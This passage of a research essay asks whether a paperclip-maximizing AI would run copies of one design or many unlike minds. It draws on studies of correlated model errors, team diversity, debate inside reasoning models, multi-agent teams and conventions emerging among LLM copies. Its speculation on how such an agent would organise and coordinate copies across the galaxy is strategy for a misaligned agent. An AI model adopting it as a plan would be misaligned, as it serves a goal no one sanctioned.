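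More recent comparisons mostly favour general models, with similar caveats. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested scientific reasoning and found that 24 general models averaged 37.3%, while four models specialized for science averaged 25.0%. The models also differed in size and training, so the gap may have little to do with specialization. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) compares a very large general model with a biology specialist trained on essentially the same biological data. On one protein task, the general model scored about 78 and the specialist scored below 3. But the general model was also larger, and its developers chose the comparison.

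Another test of specialization is whether different models are good at different things. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) predicted well which questions each model would get right, using just one ability score per model and one difficulty score per question. Allowing each model up to eight dimensions of specialization reduced the prediction error only from 0.27 to 0.24, probably because the companies behind the leading models train them all as generalists. Older and more varied collections of models did show useful differences, so the result reflects how companies build models now and doesn't establish a limit on how different minds can be.

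There is also a theoretical reason a generalist need not do worse. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a model which predicts as well as possible on an equal mixture of tasks also matches each specialist on that specialist's task. Roughly, a model's shortfall on any task can't be negative, so the average can be zero only if every shortfall is zero. Real models always fall short somewhere, and a perfect generalist might be much larger than a specialist. The proof doesn't account for the energy needed to run the models, and a specialist could still use less.

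*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues the opposite, mainly on the grounds that a system that handles only a narrow range of situations can exploit their structure and avoid the worst cases a generalist must prepare for. It also cites general models that send each input to only some of their parameters, and treats those parts as specialists inside a larger system. That description is reasonable, but developers train and copy such a model as one unit, so a billion copies would still count as one design, though a complicated one.

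### Specialized services

The engineer K. Eric Drexler predicted in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI would take the form of many services, each suited to a limited range of tasks. Some of these services would develop new ones. Together they could do almost anything without needing a single agent with its own goals.

Since then, companies have built their systems around general models, using instructions and tools to turn them into different services. Drexler's picture has therefore held up better for the roles AI systems play than for how they are designed. Companies also now run these models as agents on long tasks, which looks less like the bounded services he described.

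This history may not be a good guide to a maximizer, because whether a specialist is worth building depends on how much work it can do before a better generalist arrives. OpenAI built o1-ioi for a single contest, whereas a maximizer could make a million copies of a new specialist on its first day. If each copy did one task a day and saved 2 units per task, the agent would within half a day recover the 1,000,000 units it used to design the specialist. The specialist would then be worth building even if the agent replaced it within a week.

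## Do hard problems need unlike thinkers and internal debate?

Since copies share the blind spots of their design, a maximizer might also run minds of other designs to catch mistakes. How much these would help depends on how often they make the same mistakes as the copies.

### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose n judges estimate the same quantity and the agent averages their answers. Their errors have the same typical size, and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ. The correlation is 0 if one judge's error gives no clue to another's, and 1 if they always err together. The average is then as accurate as the average of

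n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. To see why, let each error have variance v, which measures its average squared size. The variance of the sum of the errors is nv, plus ρv for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of judges. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average, v(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. With m independent judges it would be v/m, and setting the two equal gives the formula.

A thousand judges are equivalent to about 2 independent ones if the correlation between them (ρ) is 0.5, and to about 10 if it is 0.1. The equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ, however many judges there are. At ρ = 0.5, ten judges are already equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, so adding 990 more raises that number by less than 0.2.

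Even a single-goal agent has a reason to build unlike minds. Suppose the errors of copies of one design have a correlation of 0.5, because half the variance comes from the design and half from random slips. However many copies the agent uses, their average estimate can't be more accurate than that of 2 independent judges. If it adds a second, equally good design whose errors are independent of the first's, a large panel drawn equally from both is about as accurate as 4. The agent still has to decide whether the better estimates will yield more paperclips than it gives up by building the second design and checking that it keeps the goal.

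The second design may also be less accurate. With enough copies of each design, random errors average out and only the errors due to the design remain. If the second design's typical error is twice the first's and their errors are uncorrelated, a plain average of the two has an error about 12% larger than the first design alone. Giving the first design four times as much weight instead makes the error about 11% smaller than the first design alone. But if the correlation is above 0.5, the second design should get no positive weight. In general, giving the worse design positive weight helps only if the correlation is below the better design's typical error divided by the worse one's.

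These calculations apply to estimates, which the agent can average. If it needs a proof and can check one reliably, a single success is enough, so a mind that is usually wrong may be worth running if it occasionally succeeds where the others fail.

### How alike the mistakes of current models are

Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Based on earlier research, the study gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent judges, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be worth about 2.1.

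Part of this correlation would remain even if the forecasters were perfect. If everyone correctly gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, everyone has the same error. The human figure may also come from quite different questions, so the gap between people and models could be smaller than it looks.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked instead at multiple-choice questions with known answers. In one set of results from 71 models on 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

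Models from the same company agreed more, but more accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they had different makers and architectures. Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key, where accurate models gave the same correct answer and it was marked wrong. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others. If the pattern holds for much more capable minds, the best minds a maximizer could design would be the least useful for checking one another.

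The researchers simulated how this could affect hiring, with up to 20 firms each interviewing the top quarter of applicants for a job. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each of the 20 used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none. A maximizer that had 20 designs screen its research proposals could lose good ideas in the same way.

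### The Hong–Page theorem

Hong and Page (2004) made the best-known argument that unlike minds find solutions better. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, they concluded that a team chosen at random from a pool of intelligent problem-solvers can beat a team of the best individuals.

In their simulation, a problem is a ring of 2,000 points with random heights, and the aim is to get as high as possible. Each problem-solver has a list of three step lengths, such as 3, 7 and 12. It looks 3 points ahead and moves there if that point is higher, then does the same with 7 and 12, and repeats the list until no step leads upward. A team works as a relay, with each member starting where the previous one got stuck, until no member can get any higher.

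Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the simulation in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), using step lengths from 1 to 12, which allow 1,320 problem-solvers. Over 1,000 random rings, teams of nine random problem-solvers reached an average height of 94.8, compared with 92.5 for teams of the nine best individuals. The random team did better on 97.6% of the rings. The best individuals on a ring tend to use the same steps. On one ring, all nine had both 4 and 12 on their lists, so they were likely to get stuck in the same places.

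Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain results like these. It assumes that no problem-solver makes things worse, that each one sometimes gets stuck short of the best answer, and that whenever one is stuck, another can make progress. It also assumes that one problem-solver is better on average than all the others. Under these assumptions, a large enough random team will beat an equally large team of the best individuals chosen from a much larger pool.

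### Thompson's criticism and the replies

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), argued that the theorem is nearly empty. Her example has six kinds of problem-solver, one for each face of a die. A team chosen by 50 rolls has a 99.9% chance of including all six kinds, which by assumption always find the best answer together. The best 50 from 10,000 rolls will almost certainly all be copies of the single best problem-solver, and in Hong and Page's setting 50 copies working together do no better than one. So the theorem compares a team that has every method with a team that has only one.

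She also found an error in the theorem, which can be fixed by requiring every point to have a different height. If two points have the same height, problem-solvers can pass the work back and forth between them without getting higher, and the random team may then have no advantage.

Thompson thought the theorem was irrelevant to hiring, partly because an employer can't clone job applicants. A maximizer can make clones, so in that respect the theorem applies better to it than to any human organization. But a maximizer could still benefit from extra copies. Thompson remarks that ten copies of a house-painting algorithm would paint the same wall ten times, whereas a competent agent would assign each copy a different wall.

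Thompson also reran the simulation and concluded that the random team won because of its randomness, not its diversity. Teams she chose to maximize diversity by Hong and Page's own measure did worse than the median random team. In *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, Kuehn replied that her mathematical criticisms were "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to whether the theorem holds, though he valued her discussion of randomness. In *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, Singer (2019) argued that diversity does explain the result, and that the dispute shows the need for a clearer measure of diversity.

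The measure does seem to be the problem. It counts the lists (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, because no number is in the same position, even though both problem-solvers try the same steps. Grim and colleagues chose teams that covered as many different step lengths as possible, and these teams beat the random teams by a significant margin.

Other papers question Hong and Page's result. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) changes the assumptions in an attempt to make the comparison fairer, and derives a theorem that ability trumps diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes, after a replication, that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that we can't reliably tell when from Hong and Page's models.

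### When the best individuals win

In Hong and Page's simulation, problem-solvers look for high points on a ring where the heights are random. The height of one point gives no information about the height of the next, so a problem-solver that does well on one ring may do badly on another. Experts should be able to solve new problems of the same kind. Grim and colleagues say that the best individuals in the simulation might be better described as the luckiest.

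They therefore made smoother rings, by setting random heights at scattered points and joining them with straight lines. Skill then carried over from one ring to another. Once the points were more than about four places apart on average, the team of best individuals usually did slightly better. With an average gap of six, the best individuals scored 0.760 and the random team 0.756. The random team could regain its lead if there were more step lengths to choose from, as happened with an average gap of eight when the longest step was 24 instead of 12. The random team also did better relative to the best individuals as team size increased.

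A maximizer could have enormous teams and a great many methods, and both favour variety in this model. But many of its problems would have a regular structure that lets skill carry over from one to another. Research on human groups also suggests that the kind of task matters. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* cites earlier studies which found that diversity matters more when people estimate a quantity, while ability tends to matter more on difficult technical or mathematical problems.

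More importantly, the simulation doesn't show a need for different designs. All 1,320 problem-solvers run the same search program with different step lengths, so a maximizer could get the whole advantage by giving different instructions to copies of one design, if it knew which ones to give. Different designs would help most with methods that no instruction could get the existing design to try.

### Debate inside one model

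An agent might not need several copies of itself to consider several points of view. Some language models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that these texts often resemble a conversation. One passage may contain a proposal, the next an objection, and a later one a combination of the two.

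The researchers gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to several models, including DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. These two come from the same base model, but the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1 to reason by reinforcement learning. After adjusting for the problem and the length of the text, R1 was more likely than V3 to ask and answer its own questions (by 34.5 percentage points), shift perspective (by 21.3 points) and reconcile conflicting views (by 19.1 points). The researchers report a significant increase in open conflict between perspectives only in another pair of models, made by Alibaba.

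R1 showed most of these behaviours more on harder problems. The analysis identified five perspectives in R1's reasoning on one chemistry problem, including a sceptical one that kept checking assumptions. V3 reasoned through the same problem without disagreement or a change of perspective, and reached the wrong answer.

The researchers also tested whether conversation causes better reasoning. In a smaller model derived from R1, they located a pattern of internal activity that typically goes with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". They strengthened it while the model played Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers using basic arithmetic to reach a target. For instance, a player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the pattern raised the share of correct answers from 27% to 55%, while suppressing it lowered the share to 24%. But strengthening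 it also made the model check its results much more often, which a model might be able to do without anything like a conversation. Using a statistical analysis, the researchers attributed some of the gain to checking and similar strategies, but they found a larger effect that these don't account for.

### Conversation as a by-product of training

In another experiment, Kim, Lai and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters to play Countdown. They based 90% of the reward on correct answers and 10% on correct formatting. Accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58% over 250 training steps. The model's output also came to include more self-questioning and conflicting views, although the researchers did not reward either directly.

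Shifts of perspective became more common until about step 160, then declined as the model learned to reach answers with fewer of them. This resembles the decline in exploration that Yudkowsky expects. Attempts to reconcile views hardly increased, so the model seems to have switched between approaches without combining them.

Models that first practised on written dialogues also improved faster than models that practised on monologues about the same problems. At step 40, accuracy was about 38% with dialogues and 28% with monologues. In a second small model, it was 40% and 18% at step 150. However, a version of the first model with no such practice eventually caught up with the dialogue version.

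One reason for caution is that another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted the perspectives in each text and identified their behaviours. Its counts of these behaviours agreed fairly well with a human rater's, and it was good at estimating the number of speakers in real debates when their names were hidden. But real debates have a known number of speakers, whereas a chain of thought may have only one writer who changes their mind. A second reason is that the training experiments used small models and simple tasks.

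The voices may also come from human writing. A language model learns from text in which people ask questions, disagree and correct themselves. Reinforcement learning could make the model use these habits more because they are its best way to check its work. A maximizer with a different origin might check every step just as carefully without producing anything that looked like a debate.

Each of these debates took place inside a single copy of the same design. They therefore support content variety, since the copy considers several conflicting ideas, but not design variety. They also leave the problem of correlated errors largely unsolved, because an internal critic runs on the same weights as the part it criticizes.

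### One good model or a mixture

A more direct test is to have several models answer the same question and let another model combine their answers. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) reported that a team of freely available models could outscore GPT-4o, a leading commercial model at the time, on a benchmark for following instructions. In that benchmark, a GPT-4-based judge compares each answer with one GPT-4 wrote.

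In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) replaced a team of different models with repeated answers from its best member, a method they call Self-MoA. Working alone, the six models won between 25% and 53% of their comparisons. Combining the different models' answers raised the win rate to 59%, but combining six answers from the best model raised it to 66%.

They then used three specialized models, one best at general knowledge, one at computer code and one at mathematics. In each subject, six answers from the best model beat all 13 mixtures they tried, but using this method requires knowing which model is best for the question. When they combined the three subjects into one test without telling the system which subject each question came from, the best mixture averaged 60.0% and repeated answers from the best all-round model averaged 59.7%, practically a tie.

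To see why, the researchers scored the diversity of the answers with a measure similar to an effective number of different answers. At a given quality, more diverse answers led to better results. But increasing diversity usually meant including worse models. Across the three subjects, a typical difference in the models' average accuracy affected the results 1.4 to 3.2 times as much as a typical difference in diversity.

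In another test, the researchers collected 30 answers from one model and then added a second model. Accuracy rose by about 2% when the second model was about as good as the first, and fell by more than 1.5% when it was about 5% worse. More answers from the first model were probably adding very little by then, so even a little independent information helped if it came from a good enough model.

This evidence favours a maximizer that perfects one design and runs it many times, but only for problems the design can already solve fairly often. The models were small by current standards, and most of the questions had known answers. On a research problem that the best design never solves, sixty answers may be no more useful than six. Li and colleagues note that the diversity of repeated answers tends to level off as one collects more.

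They also cite earlier work in which one model with a carefully written prompt sometimes did as well as several agents in discussion. So a team's success doesn't by itself show that it needed different members, or even discussion.

### Does training narrow the range of solutions?

Training that makes a model better at reasoning may also make its attempts more alike. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. They concluded that all the trained models' ways of reasoning were already present in the base models, and that the trained models could no longer solve some problems the base models could.

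Training can make a model more reliable on some problems while reducing the number it can solve at all. Suppose that, out of 100 problems, a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 80 on any attempt and can't solve the other 20. After training, it has a 90% chance of solving each of 60 and can't solve the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 54 on average and the base model 4. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solves 60 and the base model almost certainly solves all 80.

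A maximizer with trillions of copies could easily make 256 attempts at a problem. If it could check the answers, it might use the trained model for routine work and keep the base model for problems the trained one failed to solve. These would count as two designs, because training changed the weights. Without a way to check answers, the maximizer would gain little from the base model's extra successes, because it couldn't tell them from the failures.

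The narrowing may not be inevitable. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems at the edge of what a model can solve, has a teacher guide the model on them, and then uses reinforcement learning to make the new ways of reasoning reliable. The method raised both pass@1 and pass@256 in models from three families. But the new ways of reasoning came from the teacher. A maximizer that had reduced itself to one design would have to find another source for them, such as experiments or a large random search.

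Kim, Lai and colleagues found that reinforcement learning brought more shifts of perspective, which need not conflict with these results. They measured variety within one attempt, while Yue and colleagues measured how many problems a model could solve over many attempts. A model could learn to argue with itself on every attempt but have much the same argument each time, so one copy's thoughts might seem lively even if the thoughts of a million copies were repetitive.

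### Would ideal reasoners disagree?

All of this concerns fallible minds. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that ideal reasoners can't disagree if they have the same prior and their current probabilities are common knowledge. A prior is the set of probabilities a reasoner assigns before seeing any evidence. Common knowledge means that each reasoner knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

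Suppose it is common knowledge that Alice gives a plan a 70% chance of working and Bob gives it 40%. In every situation consistent with their common knowledge, Alice's evidence would lead her to say 70%, because otherwise her answer wouldn't be common knowledge. The plan's average chance of working over all these situations must therefore be 70%. The same argument for Bob gives an average of 40%. But both averages are taken over the same situations with the same prior, so they must be equal.

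Copies of a maximizer could meet these conditions much more closely than people do. They could start with the same prior, and they would have no selfish reason to lie. If two of them still disagreed after talking at length, the likely cause would be a fault in their reasoning or a difference in their priors.

Agents can agree without having used all their evidence. Suppose Alice and Bob each see the result of a different fair coin flip, and each estimates the chance that the two results match. Both say 50%, whatever they saw. They would learn nothing from hearing each other's estimates, but if they shared what they saw, they would know whether the results match. A maximizer's copies should therefore share their evidence as well as their conclusions when they can. Until they do, they can have good reasons to hold different beliefs.

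Aumann's reasoners also know every logical consequence of what they believe, which no physical agent can. Two copies of an agent may have the same evidence about a mathematical conjecture and still disagree, because one has spent a year looking for a proof and the other looking for a counterexample.

### A single reasoner built as a market

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The reasoner works like a market. Each statement has a share that is worth one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the reasoner's probability for the statement, so a price of 30 cents means 30%.

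The traders are simple programs that buy and sell shares according to the prices. Suppose the market gives a 50% chance to each statement that some distant digit of pi is a 7. One trader might sell these shares every time. If the digits of pi behave as if they were random, about one in ten would turn out to be a 7 as the reasoner computed them, so the trader would keep making money.

Garrabrant and colleagues require the reasoner to set its prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. In the example, the price has to settle near 10 cents to prevent the trader from doing this. They prove that a reasoner can meet the requirement, and that any reasoner that does has several other good properties. For example, its probabilities eventually become consistent with one another, and it learns to recognize many mathematical patterns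 long before it can prove them.

Their algorithm considers one more trader each day from an endless list of possible traders. It limits how much each trader can lose, adds up all their trades, and looks for prices at which the combined trades gain almost nothing, however the open questions turn out. The reasoner therefore has one probability for each statement at any time, but it gets that probability by balancing many strategies that bet against one another.

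This is the strongest theoretical reason to expect lasting disagreement inside a single-goal agent. The traders can disagree indefinitely because there is always more mathematics to settle and new traders keep arriving. But the traders are strategies, not whole minds, and one algorithm runs them all. The algorithm starts by giving each trader half the weight of the one before it on the list, so the effective number of traders by starting weight is only 4, even though the list is endless. A trader's influence on prices then depends on how it trades.

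The algorithm is also far too slow to use in practice. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a market of traders is one way to reason well with limited computing power, but a maximizer might find a faster way without anything like traders.

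## Distance, central control and culture among copies

The market-like reasoner that Garrabrant and colleagues describe has one price for each statement, which all its traders see at once. Traders at different stars would see only old prices, because no signal travels faster than light. An agent that thinks quickly over a large region therefore has to do much of its thinking in separate places, which is where Chlipala's argument from delay starts. How many separate thinkers the agent needs depends on how fast they think and how far apart they are.

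### How large one mind can be

Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, reviews what physics allows in very large computers, including "Jupiter brains", which are computers the size of a planet. He compares the latency of a system, the time a signal takes to pass between its parts, with the time one part takes to do a single step of work:

S = length / (signal speed × step time)

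When S is about 1, a part takes roughly one step while waiting for a message from the far side of the system, compared with a million steps when S is a million.

Sandberg calculates an S of 1 for a human brain, assuming steps of a thousandth of a second, signals that travel at 100 metres per second and a length of 10 centimetres. His later note, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, gives a range of 0.1 to 10, because some signals take much longer than others. By either estimate, the parts of a brain can communicate fairly well.

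A signal traveling at the speed of light (c) takes up to 2R/c to cross a sphere of radius R, and an average of 36R/(35c) to travel between two random points inside it. In a computer the size of Jupiter, which has a radius of about 70,000 km, the average delay would be about 0.24 seconds. If the computer's parts took a nanosecond (a billionth of a second) per step, each could take about 240 million steps in that time. A human brain would need nearly three days to take that many steps.

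The delays grow quickly beyond a single planet:

| System | Signal delay | Nanosecond steps during the delay | Time a human brain needs for as many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter-sized computer (average) | 0.24 seconds | 240 million | 3 days |
| Swarm of computers around the Sun at Earth's distance (average) | 11 minutes | 660 billion | 21 years |
| From one side of Neptune's orbit to the other | 8.3 hours | 30 trillion | 950 years |
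| From one side of the Milky Way to the other | about 100,000 years | 3 × 10²¹ | 100 billion years |

A large mind could stay unified by thinking slowly. According to Sandberg's note, a computer with a radius of 6,000 km, a little smaller than the Earth, could keep all its parts synchronized at about 25 steps per second. A mind as wide as the Milky Way could take one step every 100,000 years. If it had started at the Big Bang, it would by now have taken about 138,000 steps, as many as a human brain takes in a little over two minutes.

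Slower computers also give off less heat, which is harder to remove from a larger solid object because it has less surface for its volume. Sandberg considers a sphere packed with quantum-dot circuits, a proposed type of very small switch. At full speed, it would overheat with a radius above about 470 metres. At 3% of full speed, each part would give off a thousandth of the heat, and the radius could be 470 kilometres. The larger sphere would do about 30 million times as much computing in total.

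But the larger sphere would be less unified. A signal travels about 30 times as far during one of the slower steps, so the largest region that can stay synchronized is about 30 times as wide. The whole sphere is 1,000 times as wide, which means it contains about 30,000 times as many such regions as the smaller sphere. So even an agent that slowed down to get more computing would end up with more separate parts.

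Connections take up space too. Sandberg's 1999 paper describes a computer called Zeus, a diamond-like sphere with a radius of 9,000 km. Each of its processing units is about a third of a millimetre across and has 100 links. On average, only one of these goes to a distant unit, but the links still fill about 2,200 times as much space as the units. All the processing fits into a surface layer 1,350 metres deep, and nearly everything beneath it is wiring. A larger Zeus would need longer links, so it would have to give even more of its volume to wiring or connect its distant parts more sparsely.

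Sandberg suggests that a very large mind could cope with delay by having many levels. Human brains already do this to some extent. Fast systems handle most perception and movement, and slower systems, each made up of many fast ones, step in when needed. People still feel they have a single mind, even though parts of their brains act several hundred milliseconds before they become aware of it. With more levels, a mind could be much larger, and its top levels much slower. Sandberg adds that the universe might seem to move at a convenient speed to a civilization organized this way, but seem frozen to its individual members.

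### Separate thinkers can share a design

Communication delay makes distant minds differ in content, but not necessarily in design. A maximizer could use the same design everywhere and send the same updates to every star.

The updates would arrive at different times, though. Suppose a planner at the centre of the Milky Way sends out a new version of the design every 1,000 years. The signals take about 50,000 years to reach the edge, so about 50 versions are in use at once, with the newest nearest the centre. If minds are spread evenly over the galaxy's disc, the effective number of designs is about 41 rather than 50, because the outer rings hold more minds than the inner ones. Discounting for similarity between versions could bring the effective number close to 1.

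The agent could avoid this mixture by giving each version a starting date at least 50,000 years ahead. Every region would then switch at the same time, but to a design at least 50,000 years old.

Regions in other galaxies may eventually move out of reach of any new message, because space is expanding. Each will then keep its design unless it changes that design itself. Distance makes such changes harder for the agent to correct, but it doesn't cause them.

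Sharing a design can also make up for some of the lost communication. If two distant copies need to choose the same one of two incompatible docking ports for their probes, each can ask what it would do in the other's place. Or both can follow a rule they have had from the start, such as choosing the port that uses less metal. Both methods work only when the choice depends on things both copies know. Still, minds with different designs would find it harder to predict one another, so long delays give the agent a reason to keep its minds alike.

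### Who makes the decisions

The simplest arrangement is to have one planner, with machines everywhere else that only carry out its orders. This works well for problems that stay the same, such as how to bend wire. Suppose instead that local conditions change at random, about once every ten years, and each change makes the old orders useless. If a report and its reply take two years in total, about 18% of orders will be out of date when they arrive. If they take a hundred years, almost all of them will be.

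A hierarchy divides decisions according to how long they can wait. A planner for the whole galaxy might decide which star clusters to harvest over the next ten million years, while a planner at one star schedules the mining and another aboard a ship avoids a collision. These planners have different roles but could all share one design. The agent might still prefer a different design for the galactic planner, since a mind that makes one decision every thousand years has time to think very carefully about each one.

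The agent could also let each region plan for itself and periodically merge what the regions have learned, as Patel imagines for the copies in an automated firm. Signal delay limits how quickly one region can benefit from another's discovery. Between merges, the regions would have different beliefs, and if merging is as difficult as Hanson suspects, those differences could build up.

*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) gives a small example of agents that share designs but decide locally. The researchers trained two policies, one for each of two types of building, in about 27 minutes. They then used the same two policies, without further training, to run groups of 7 to 1,000 agents. Each agent made its own decisions, and the agents agreed on a common value that helped them respect a shared limit.

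### Teams with and without a centre

Researchers have compared some of these arrangements in teams of language models. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study from Google and MIT, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers used five arrangements:

- a single agent
- independent agents that never communicate, whose results a program simply joins together
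- a centralized team, in which one agent assigns the work and checks the results
- a decentralized team, whose members all discuss the problem with one another
- a hybrid, with a coordinator and some direct discussion between members

A revised version of the study covers 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). All the arrangements had the same tools and instructions and a matched computing budget. This was important because a team that uses more computing might do better for that reason alone. The average success rates on five of the six benchmarks were:

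| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Planning in the game *Minecraft* | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

On the sixth, which involved tasks such as system administration, centralized teams scored 27.8% and single agents 34.4%.

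Whether a team helped depended mostly on whether it could divide the task. In financial analysis, one agent could read a company's official filings while another followed the news and a third looked at its operations. The *Minecraft* tasks, by contrast, required a few steps in a fixed order. One centralized team assigned one agent to look up a recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. The agents' messages took up computing that a single agent would have used for the task.

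The difference between centralized and decentralized teams was small by comparison. Centralized teams did slightly better on financial analysis and software, and decentralized teams did better on the other three tasks in the table. These results give a maximizer no general reason to prefer central control.

Centralized teams seemed better at containing mistakes. Kim, Gu and colleagues estimated how much extra work came from failures of coordination, with a single agent scoring 1. Centralized teams scored 4.4, decentralized teams 7.8 and independent agents 17.2. Final results differed much less, with the teams failing at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of single agents. Once the researchers controlled for other factors, the scores for extra work didn't significantly predict success by themselves.

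To test teams related to the idea of a clever planner directing simple machines, researchers mixed stronger and weaker models in teams doing web research. With all three companies' models, centralized teams did better with strong workers and a weak coordinator than with the reverse. This is evidence against using simple workers for research, but we can infer little from it about machines that only mine iron.

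Mixing models didn't help much overall. In a preliminary test of 13 mixed teams, the centralized ones scored on average 12.6 percentage points below teams using only the stronger model. The decentralized ones scored 2 points above those single-model teams, mostly because of their stronger member.

Adding agents also tended to hurt performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Of the patterns the researchers found, this one held up best in their statistical checks. The number of turns a team took also grew faster than the team's size. By the researchers' formula, doubling a large team would more than triple the number of turns. But they tested teams of at most nine agents, so extending the formula to a trillion copies would be guesswork.

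### Later studies of larger teams

Later studies have tested the same question with different tasks and ways of coordinating. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents doing web-development tasks each used the fewest tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in teams of about eight. In larger teams, coordination work outweighed the savings. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) concludes that anyone proposing a team of agents to serve users has to show that it beats a single agent.

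*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) reports a much more favourable result. Its agents publish their findings to a shared datastore and can cite one another's messages, which helps the useful ones stand out. No central controller assigns jobs or ranks messages. Performance kept improving up to 128 agents, while the other systems in the comparison showed the same diminishing or negative returns as in earlier studies. The researchers attribute those returns to agents having to read an unlimited amount of one another's output.

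The agents used one another's work. In one test, 9% of correct answers from teams of two relied on a message about a key document that the answering agent had never opened. In teams of eight, the share was 24%. An agent that failed at every step did little damage, because no other agent was waiting for it.

A system like this would suit a maximizer better than constant discussion. Each region could publish its discoveries and use whatever had arrived from elsewhere, however old. But the agents in all these studies could exchange messages almost immediately, so the results don't show how well any arrangement would work with delays of a thousand years.

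Regions too far apart to talk could be very productive even if they never coordinated, because each would mostly be making paperclips from its own matter. The independent agents in the Google and MIT study, which these regions might seem to resemble most, did worst on several tasks, but those agents all worked on the same problem, and nobody checked their results before combining them.

### Would copies develop cultures?

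A difference between groups is cultural only if members learn it from one another and wouldn't each have picked it up alone. Copies near a dim star might all save energy because each learned that energy is scarce there, which is adaptation to the star, or because later copies imitated the first ones, which is culture. To tell which, the agent could move a new copy from one group to another and see whether it picks up habits that its new surroundings don't explain.

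In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested whether copies of one language model would develop shared conventions. Each population in the main experiment had 24 copies. In each round, randomly paired copies each chose a name from a list of ten letters. Both copies in a pair gained points if their choices matched and lost points if they didn't. Each copy could see its last five interactions, but its instructions didn't mention that it belonged to a larger group.

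Nobody rewarded the whole population for agreeing, but populations of all four models tested reached agreement. With three of the models, one letter had become dominant by about the fifteenth round, and the least advanced model took longer. Populations of 200 copies agreed in a similar number of rounds.

Two populations of the same model could settle on different letters. They would then differ in a socially learned habit even though all their members had the same weights, a very simple case of cultural variety without design variety. Within each population, though, the convention removed variety, because every member ended up choosing the same letter.

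Shared designs also limited how much the populations differed. Some letters won more often than others, and the favourites depended on the model. When the researchers offered the whole alphabet, populations consistently settled on A, because individual copies already preferred it.

Suppose a maximizer has many isolated groups, each choosing one of ten standards. If every standard is equally likely to be chosen, the effective number of standards across the groups is 10. If the preferences in the groups' shared design give one standard a 70% chance and the other nine equal shares of the rest, the effective number is about 3.6. If the design always leads to the same choice, the number is 1. These chances are invented, but they show how a shared design could lead groups that had never met to develop much the same culture.

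A population could favour one name even when its members started without a preference. In one case, copies that matched on their first try almost always kept the same name, and those that didn't almost always switched. By the third interaction, the copies had begun to respond differently to the two names even when their memories were otherwise equivalent, and this small difference grew as they played. A maximizer might therefore test a copy in isolation, find no bias, and still see the same unplanned habit appear in one colony after another.

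The researchers then added copies that always used a rival name. If there were enough of them, the whole population switched to that name. Otherwise, both names stayed in use. The number needed depended on the model and on the name being replaced. An owner could use this to restore a standard in a region that had dropped it, but a group of faulty copies could spread a bad habit in the same way.

These conventions existed only in the copies' memories. If the agent reset every copy at once, as Shulman's superorganism might, the conventions would disappear, although copies with the same design might well develop them again. If it reset the copies one at a time, each fresh copy could probably learn the conventions from the others.

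### Influence on Moltbook

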